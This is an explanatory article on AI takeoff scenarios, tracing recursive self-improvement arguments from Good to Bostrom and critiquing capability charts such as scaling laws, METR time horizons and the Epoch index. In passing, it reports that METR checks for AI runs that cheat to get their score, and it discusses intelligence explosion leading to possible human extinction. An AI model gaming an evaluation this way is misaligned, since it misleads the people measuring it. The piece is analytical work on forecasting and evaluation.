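# AI takeoff stories built on scaling curves, and the claim of a critical threshold of general intelligence

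## The takeoff story and where it came from

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers disagree about whether it will happen and, if it does, whether it will last days or decades. The version most people encounter starts with a chart on which machine ability stays nearly flat for years and then turns upward, with human level marked just ahead. According to the story, once machines reach that level, they will take over the work of designing machines, and each generation will build a better one. Machines will soon be far more intelligent than people, which will lead to either a cure for every disease or human extinction.

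Told that way it sounds like a single prediction. It contains at least six claims, and accepting one of them doesn't commit anybody to the next:

1. Capability fits on one scale, so that it makes sense to rank machines against each other and against people.
2. The curve on that scale will continue at its present rate, or steepen.
3. Somewhere along it lies a critical threshold, a level at which a small further gain produces a very large change in what a system can do or how fast it improves.
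4. AI then improves itself, by doing the research that produces better AI, which does that research better still. This is recursive self-improvement. When it is strong enough that progress keeps speeding up, people call it an intelligence explosion.
5. The improving systems pass human level and keep going.
6. The outcome is extreme, either very good or very bad.

Different people supplied these parts over about half a century, and some of them would have rejected the whole.

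### A machine that designs machines

Self-improvement is among the oldest parts of the takeoff story. Alan Turing thought it probable in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes the remark in a timeline of early ideas. The statistician I. J. Good (1959) supplied a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He argued that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He already considered both utopia and extermination possible, and thought the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problems people gave them.

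Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated 1965) turned this into an argument from a definition. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine can design better machines than people can, and its successors can design better ones still. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

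Good's argument depends mostly on his definition of the machine, which already beats everyone at every kind of intellectual work. It therefore implies very little about a system that beats experts at some intellectual work and fails at the rest. The argument also doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. A series of machines, each better than the last by a shrinking margin, would fit the argument without ever producing an explosion.

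The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff put numbers on the loop. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, began from the observation that the price of computing halved about every four years, thanks to a community of at most several thousand scientists and engineers. He then imagined somebody spending a fixed sum each year on machines able to do those scientists' work. Let *c* be the size of the whole research community, human and artificial, with the human community counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *R* the yearly spending. Solomonoff assumed two things:

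- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*. Spending adds artificial researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper.
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*. The percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Halving every four years with *c* = 1 gives *A* = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17.

Together they give d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2. Because of the squared term, each doubling of *c* takes about half as long as the one before once *c* is large, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If a year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth of the human community's capacity, *c* goes to infinity in about 11 years. Cutting that budget to a tenth only delays this to about 21 years.

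Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down before that date, and predicted growth by a factor of at least 100 over the 11 years. The assumption he trusted least was that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so only because engineers kept finding new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and about those not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". His other assumption, that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, is as questionable, since he offered no data to support it.

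The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the event its popular name. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) defines the singularity as the point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge argues by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die, whereas people run the test in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would leave us about as far behind as we left the animals. Vinge expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030, largely because hardware was improving steadily. Unusually, he also described what we would see if it never came. Hardware curves would level off early in the 2000s because people couldn't automate the design work needed to sustain them, and the world would have very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke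 up".

### Brains on a chart

Vinge took his estimates of the brain's computing power partly from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, which detects edges and motion. Computer vision programs that do a similar job need about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated its computing power at 100 million MIPS. He also plotted brains and computers on one chart of computing power and memory. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, then extended the hardware trend and projected that cheap machines would have that power in the 2020s.

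The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) estimated the brain's computing power from the bottom up in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain. Ten billion brains make 2 × 10²⁶ for the human race. He compared both figures with the computing power that $1,000 buys. His figure for one brain is 200 times Moravec's, if one instruction counts as one calculation. The difference hardly matters on a fast exponential, because a factor of 200 is fewer than eight doublings, or under eight years at Kurzweil's rate of one a year.

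The chart doesn't show whether a machine with a brain's worth of hardware can do what a brain does. Kurzweil accepted that it might not, and called the hardware necessary but not sufficient. More recently, people have tried to fill this gap with charts that put performance itself on the vertical axis, usually measured by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The horizontal axis shows either the date or the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A capability curve is any plot of some measure of what AI systems can do against time or computing power.

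### Why an exponential has no knee

Many of these charts use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Every doubling adds the same height, so exponential growth, meaning growth with a constant doubling time, appears as a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The line bends upward if the doubling time shrinks and flattens if growth is running into a ceiling.

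On a linear axis, an exponential seems to lie flat and then shoot up. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, called the point where the trend becomes noticeable the "knee of the curve", and he thought technology was just beginning to reach it. The blogger amitp (2005), in *Singularity is near*, objected that exponentials have no knees. A small example shows that the apparent bend depends on where the chart ends. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a chart scaled to fit ten years, the top is 1,024 and the line reaches an eighth of the height in year seven, which looks like the bend. On a chart scaled to fit twenty years, the top is about a million, the first ten years lie along the bottom, and the line doesn't reach an eighth of the height until year seventeen.

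Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that if Benjamin Franklin had plotted progress in 1800, he would have concluded that the singularity was happening right then. Part of Kelly's case used a chart of Kurzweil's with both axes logarithmic and time counted back from the present. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil agreed that nobody should extend a line on such a chart. He also conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that the levels it passes through can differ in importance. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the later growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world, even though it had exactly the same shape.

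That seems right, and it means Kurzweil can't rely on the knee of the curve. Whether 10 million nodes matter more than 10,000 depends on what people can do with a network of that size, which can't be determined from the curve.

Solomonoff's equations are a different case. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, points out that a literal singularity requires growth faster than any exponential. Such a curve bends upward even on a logarithmic axis, and it reaches infinity on the same date whatever scale the chart uses. Kurzweil believed he had found a milder upward bend in real data, where computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000.

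### What the argument needs, and how fast it runs

The philosopher David Chalmers asked what someone would have to deny to escape the conclusion. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) defines three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. All three hold only "absent defeaters", such as a catastrophe or a decision to stop. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

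These premises don't include a capability curve. Chalmers supported the first mainly with the prospect of emulating a brain, and he distrusted extrapolation from hardware because he thought software was the bottleneck. So a person can reject every curve used to argue that superintelligence is near and still expect it eventually.

The argument needs intelligence to be comparable across systems, which Chalmers openly stated as an assumption. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he responded to 26 published commentaries. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had complained that any measure humans devise will be too human-centred to be accurate. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised a harder problem, which is that the gains could shrink with each generation. If they were 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, the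 total would never pass 20. Chalmers replied that his definitions require some minimum gain at every step. This answers the logical objection, but not the practical one of whether real systems could keep making that gain. By his count, about four of the commentaries endorsed a singularity, eleven leaned that way or were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it.

Chalmers also distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which minds get faster but not more intelligent. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by researchers, and that the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and all of them fit into four years. Vinge doubted that speed alone would go very far, and asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand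 years, would arrive at a single human insight.

The human-level milestone is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ, and matching the best experts is much harder than matching average people. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. This is a considerably lower standard than Chalmers's, which requires a gap like the one between human and mouse.

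Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treated the time between the two milestones as a separate subject. He argued that the speed of takeoff depends on how much effort goes into improving the system and how hard it is to improve. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, he called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. People have since used the terms more loosely, with "fast" covering days to months and "slow" meaning years or more, so a takeoff lasting a few years is moderate by Bostrom's definition but slow by the looser one. The length matters because it limits what anyone can do in response. For example, a government has time to pass a law during a two-year takeoff but can do very little if the takeoff lasts two days.

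### Fast, accelerating, or past a threshold

Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on AI risk, sorted talk of the singularity into three schools, which he called accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Arguments about capability curves also mix separate claims. People offer evidence that progress is fast as if it showed that progress is accelerating or that a threshold lies ahead, but any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

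Progress can be fast even when its growth rate is constant. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, but its growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and no level on that line has to be a critical threshold.

A process can accelerate without being fast. In Kurzweil's account of evolution, the first steps of life took billions of years and the major changes of the Cambrian period took tens of millions, which is an enormous acceleration but still slow. In his explanation, each stage supplies better tools for the next, and this feedback operates throughout, with no critical level at which it starts.

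Slow, steady change can also cross a threshold. Water that warms by one degree an hour still boils, and the temperature record up to 99 degrees contains no sign of it. A reader made much the same objection in a comment on Kelly's essay, arguing that the important question was about a change in the rules rather than the rate. Kelly admitted conflating the two and agreed that such a transition could come any day, whatever the curves look like.

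A steep line on a logarithmic axis is evidence of speed, and an upward bend is evidence of acceleration, but neither is evidence of a threshold. That evidence has to come from what systems start being able to do at a given level, or from what happens to research once they take part in it. Sceptics likewise can't rule out a threshold by showing that the line is straight.

Kelly posted his essay again in 2026 because people still believed they were living through a singularity. One reader replied with the opening of an essay published that January by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Good, Solomonoff and Vinge were reasoning about machines that nobody had built. As of late 2026, the leading companies use AI in the research that produces their next AI, so part of Good's loop exists, but people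 looking at the same measurements disagree about whether runaway growth has begun.

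## What the capability charts measure

The shape of a capability curve depends on the measure chosen for its vertical axis. Arguments about takeoff mostly use four measures: a model's error at predicting text, the computing power used to train it, the length of the tasks it can finish, and an index that combines its results on many benchmarks. The same models, plotted over the same years, can form a straight line on one measure and a steep bend on another.

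### Prediction error

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. The model gives every possible token a probability. If it gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, its error on that token is −ln *p*. The average error over all tokens is the model's loss, and lower is better.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss from a model's size, training data and training compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early ones in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Where neither data nor compute was the constraint, they found

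*L* = (*N*₀/*N*)⁰·⁰⁷⁶

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *N*₀ is a constant. Each doubling of size cuts the loss by about 5%. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted size and data together, with *D* for the number of training tokens:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/*D*⁰·²⁸

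The 1.69 is a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more data, lowers the loss to 1.86, which raises the typical probability the model gives the right token from about 14.4% to 15.5%. The floor is also uncertain, because Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues got 1.82 when they refitted the published data in 2024. That would leave a model like Chinchilla much less room to improve.

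Nobody can tell from such a formula what the larger model will be able to do. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives to those answers rises from 1% to 99%. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by less than 0.0005. The loss can therefore fall smoothly whether particular abilities develop gradually or all at once.

One advantage of loss over a test score is that no model ever reaches 100%. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published a record in November 2026 of how its models' perplexity (*e* to the power of the loss) had improved during pretraining, and proposed using it to pace development. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) compares loss with reaction time in people. Reaction time is a real quantity and is somewhat related to intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as clever.

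### Effective compute

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, built his forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024) by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that the physical compute used in the largest training runs grew by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year, and that better algorithms reduced the compute needed by about the same factor. Needing a third of the compute is equivalent to having three times the hardware, so he multiplied the two factors and called the product effective compute.

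By this count, GPT-4 was 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude above GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and Aschenbrenner expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027. He accounted separately, and more roughly, for what he called "unhobbling", such as training a raw model to act as a chatbot or giving it tools.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) divides the growth differently. It multiplies three yearly factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. The paper rounds the product, 11.25, down to 10, which gives ten-billion-fold growth over a decade. These totals are very rough, because the paper also cites an estimate of 6 for algorithms, which would make the ten-year figure about 3,000 times larger.

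The algorithmic factor is the hardest to measure. Researchers can count chips and dollars, but they have to infer efficiency by choosing a level of performance and comparing how much compute old and new methods need to reach it. The result depends on the test they choose, and the comparison is impossible if the old method could never have reached that level.

Effective compute is also an input. Genewein and colleagues point out that exponential growth in effective compute gives exponential growth in ability if ability is proportional to compute, but only steady progress if each equal step in ability needs ten times the compute. Aschenbrenner linked compute to ability by analogy, comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. This comparison is a judgement about two models, and counting orders of magnitude of compute doesn't make it more precise.

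### Task length in human hours

The chart that people now cite most in these arguments comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring a system by the length of task it can complete, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. They called this the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

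1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. The original ones ran from one second to 16 hours.
2. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of them as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For some tasks it uses an expert's estimate.
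3. It runs the AI six times on every task and checks for runs in which the system got its score by cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of task length, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

The curve is logistic. If *t* is the length of a task, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are (*h*/*t*)ᵇ. At *t* = *h* the odds are even, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The exponent *b* sets how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer.

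The horizon measures only task difficulty, though people often take it for the time an AI can work unattended. The AI is typically several times faster than the human on tasks it completes. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

By this measure, GPT-2 could complete tasks that take people about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, could complete tasks that take them about 50 minutes. METR found that this task length has doubled every seven months since 2019, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024.

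### One system, several horizons

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model of these results in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). The model assumes that an AI has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of task time. Its chance of finishing then falls exponentially with task length, from one half at the 50% horizon to one quarter at twice that length. The 50% horizon therefore determines all the others. If the 50% horizon is *h*, the 80% horizon is the length *t* at which 0.5 to the power *t*/*h* equals 0.8, which is about 0.32*h*.

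METR's early figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, don't fit the half-life model. The 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon.

A logistic curve through those two points is much flatter than Ord's. It gives Opus 4.5 a 33% chance of completing a 16-hour task, where the half-life model gives 10%. So the system failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant failure rate implies. The most likely reason is that length is only part of what makes a task hard for an AI. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Ord's model could still be right about each task separately, because pooling tasks with different failure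 rates per minute produces a flatter curve.

The same system can therefore be described as "a five-hour AI" or "a half-hour AI". Which description is more useful depends on how much a failure matters. Someone who can check answers by machine and try again may be happy with a 50% success rate, or even 5%. But if the system has to carry out twenty steps in a row unattended, it needs a success rate far above 80% on each step.

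Time horizons at higher levels of reliability are mostly guesswork. The logistic curve for Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about seven seconds when extended to 99% reliability, and the half-life model gives four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would ruin the estimate.

The highest reading on METR's page as of its May 2026 update was for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. It was about 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80%, a ratio of 0.19. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours weren't reliable with its tasks.

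### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI takes results that already exist on many benchmarks and puts them on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where it goes by the name of item response theory. Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which is large if a small gain in ability changes the score a lot. Lewis gives the formula as

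score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

On a benchmark with slope 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit higher in ability scores 73%, two units higher 88%, and three units higher 95%. Each additional unit of ability raises the score by less, so the index can keep climbing while a benchmark approaches its ceiling.

The formula also lets Epoch compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 27% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 88%, which puts them three units apart. If the newer model scores 27% on a hard benchmark and a third, even newer model scores 88%, the third model is three units above the second and six above the first. Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand, so Epoch searches for the values that best fit all the scores together.

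The zero point and the size of a unit are conventions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a similar index for mathematics, scaled to match the ECI by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5 scored 2.7. GPT-5's score of 150 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but that doesn't mean it is 15% more capable.

Lewis's more serious complaint is about the gaps between models. The equal steps come from the choice of σ. Other curves fit the scores about as well and would keep the models in the same order, but with different gaps between them. People also design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models. A burst of mathematics and coding tests, just as developers were training models for those subjects, could bias the whole scale towards what those models do best. Lewis thinks this may account for some of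 the acceleration that the ECI shows in 2024. He hasn't shown this, but the possibility weakens the argument that the ECI and the time horizon confirm each other, since both depend heavily on the same kinds of task.

### Tidy tasks, hired testers and a full scale

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a definite right answer. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that METR's researchers scored the messiness of the longer tasks on a 16-point scale, and that the average was 3.2 and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

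The human timings are shaky too. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR says that its testers probably take longer than a professional would, because they start each task without prior context. When it gave contractors maintenance tasks from its own codebase, they took roughly ten times as long as its staff. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

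On a logarithmic axis, a tenfold error that applies equally to every task shifts the whole line by 3.3 doublings without changing its slope. At four months per doubling, the line then reaches any given level 13 months later. But knowing the project probably saves more time on a week-long task than on a one-minute task. In that case, the error grows with task length and the slope is wrong too.

The task suite can also saturate. METR can only locate the point where an AI starts to fail if the suite has enough tasks that the AI fails. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting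 harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, objects to the alarm over the Mythos reading in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar for a technology whose main problem has been reliability, and that Mythos hadn't exhausted METR's tasks at 80%, let alone 95%. He also notes that the chart covers only software, so it doesn't show that Mythos can do most things a person can do in 16 hours. He attributes much of the recent gain to tools attached to the models, such as code interpreters, rather than to larger models.

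METR accepts that its chart covers mainly software, and says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do all jobs. It partly answers the objection about reliability. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so METR expects the same at higher levels. If so, Marcus's objection only delays the forecast. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is 3.4 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, a delay of about 14 months at the faster pace. But this answer fails if some errors occur regardless of task length. An AI that fails 2% of even the shortest tasks has no 99% horizon, however fast its 50% horizon grows. For other kinds of work, METR found similar exponential trends in several domains, though the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. Marcus's point about tools matters for whether larger models alone will sustain the trend, but much less for what the whole system can do.

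METR has since tried to widen the test, releasing Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff didn't consider any AI-designed evaluation useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness matters more than the tasks' small share of the test suite suggests, because they come closer to the part of AI research that a self-improving system would have to take over.

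### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how AI agents performed on real work given to them by the company's own researchers. An AI classifier reviewed sessions from January to July, estimated how long a human would have needed, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose over the period, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a human four to eight hours.

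The futurist Ramez Naam used the company's chart to estimate an 80% horizon of roughly 15 minutes for unaided work, since agents succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a human under 15 minutes. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks was 3 hours. For OpenAI's own models, Naam converted ECI scores using Epoch's rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of the horizon, and got about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. In a later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he argues that the gap between such extrapolations and work inside the companies is growing.

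Naam is probably right that research is harder for AI than the benchmarks are, and he acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. But several of the differences could account for much of the gap:

- METR's hours are those of an outsider who has never seen the project. If OpenAI's classifier estimated how long a researcher who knows the code would take, the tenfold difference between METR's contractors and staff would turn 15 minutes into two and a half hours.
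- METR timed people on most of its tasks, while OpenAI's task lengths are all estimates.
- A researcher who sees an agent going slightly wrong will correct it. The session then no longer counts as unaided, though the agent might have recovered.
- Researchers choose what to delegate. As they trust the agents more they may hand over harder work, which would lower the success rate while the agents improved.

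The 80% figure is also very sensitive to small changes in the success rate, because the curve is so flat. If 6% of the requests were impossible as stated, leaving them out would raise an 80% success rate to 85%, which would nearly double the horizon on a curve like Opus 4.5's.

Success rates at a fixed task length are easier to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November update, reports that from March to October agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes the company's warning that some of this increase may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length, and a single horizon for "AI research" averages over all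 kinds. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users.

### The same progress in different units

Lee gives rounded 50% horizons for a series of leading models. The last two columns below show each model's gain over the previous one, in hours and in doublings.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Gain in hours | Gain in doublings |
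|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 0.06 | 3.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 9 | 2.0 |

AI models' time horizon grew about 50 times as fast from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 as from GPT-4 to o1 when measured in hours per year, but about twice as fast when measured in doublings per year. The same data can therefore look like an explosion or a moderate acceleration, depending on the unit. If the horizon is converted to points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), at Epoch's rate of five points per doubling, steady exponential growth becomes a straight line on a linear axis.

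Lewis argues for using the logarithm because the time people need for tasks rises exponentially as the tasks get harder. An AI that improves steadily will therefore pass through tasks whose length in human hours grows exponentially, so the curve partly reflects how much longer people take on harder tasks. He also shows that treating hours as units of ability leads to a strange result. METR's revised figures are 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, so the step between two successive versions of one product would be larger than all previous progress in AI.

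The logarithm of human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with that logarithm. He found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Almost all of the gain from GPT-4 to o1 falls within the 2-to-30-minute range.

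Hours are still the right unit for an employer deciding how large a job to give an AI. Doublings are better for judging whether AI development is speeding up, because they at least don't make steady exponential growth look like an explosion.

Measuring capability in money gives a chart yet another shape. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement for the same cost. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizon was zero, despite hours-long horizons on METR's software tasks. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the highest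 horizon estimate was $3,300. A chart in these units stays at zero and then rises, like the threshold in the takeoff story, but the rise begins only where an AI first becomes cheaper than a person at some budget. That point would come later if human researchers charged less.

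## Fitting different curves to the same points

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a formula under which the world's population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, so this is one of the few forecasts of a singularity that anyone can check from start to finish.

Their starting point was that people can talk to each other. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for space, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills. People can cooperate, and von Foerster's group supposed that a larger population would cope better with its environment and so grow at a higher percentage rate. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got the best fit from

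*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − *t*)⁰·⁹⁹

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The typical error was 7%, and the margin on the date was 5.5 years either way. They also worked out that Charlemagne, given the formula and the population figures available to him, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. Time magazine reported that von Foerster didn't really expect an infinite population.

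The formula gives about 470 billion people for July 2026. The actual number is about 8.3 billion, according to the United Nations projection in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), or 8.2 billion, according to the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026).

Population growth began to slow long before the total fell below the formula's curve. The formula implies a yearly growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left until doomsday in 2026, which is 1.7% for 1968. David Roodman, who studied long-run growth for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020, puts the actual rate that year at 2.1%. That was the peak, and the rate for 2026 is 0.83%. But because the population had been growing faster than the formula required, the total stayed close to the curve for another 25 years. According to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, it was still slightly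 ahead in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday. By then the formula required growth of 3% a year, and the population soon fell behind for good. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), notes that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts. So anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the forecast was holding up for two decades after growth had begun to slow.

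Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half the 1960 rate, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). The 24 data points could not have shown this decline because they all predate it.

### Three formulas

Von Foerster's curve is a hyperbola. Most arguments about AI progress choose between this and two other shapes:

- **Exponential:** *N* = *N*₀*e*ᵃᵗ. The percentage growth rate is a constant, *a*, so the doubling time is constant too.
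- **Logistic:** *N* = *K*/(1 + *e*⁻ᵃ⁽ᵗ⁻ᵐ⁾). The growth rate is *a*(1 − *N*/*K*), which falls to zero as *N* approaches a ceiling, *K*. At date *m* the curve reaches half its ceiling. This is its inflection point, after which each month adds less than the month before. People also call it an S-curve or a sigmoid.
- **Hyperbolic:** *N* = *C*/(*t*₀ − *t*)ᵏ. The growth rate is *k*/(*t*₀ − *t*), which rises as *N* does, and *N* becomes infinite at date *t*₀.

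Only the hyperbola becomes infinite at a finite date, *t*₀. An exponential takes the same time for every doubling, so it is finite at every date, and a logistic never exceeds *K*. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time remaining, so infinitely many doublings occur before *t*₀. When *k* = 1, that fraction is a half, as in Solomonoff's loop once machines do most of the research.

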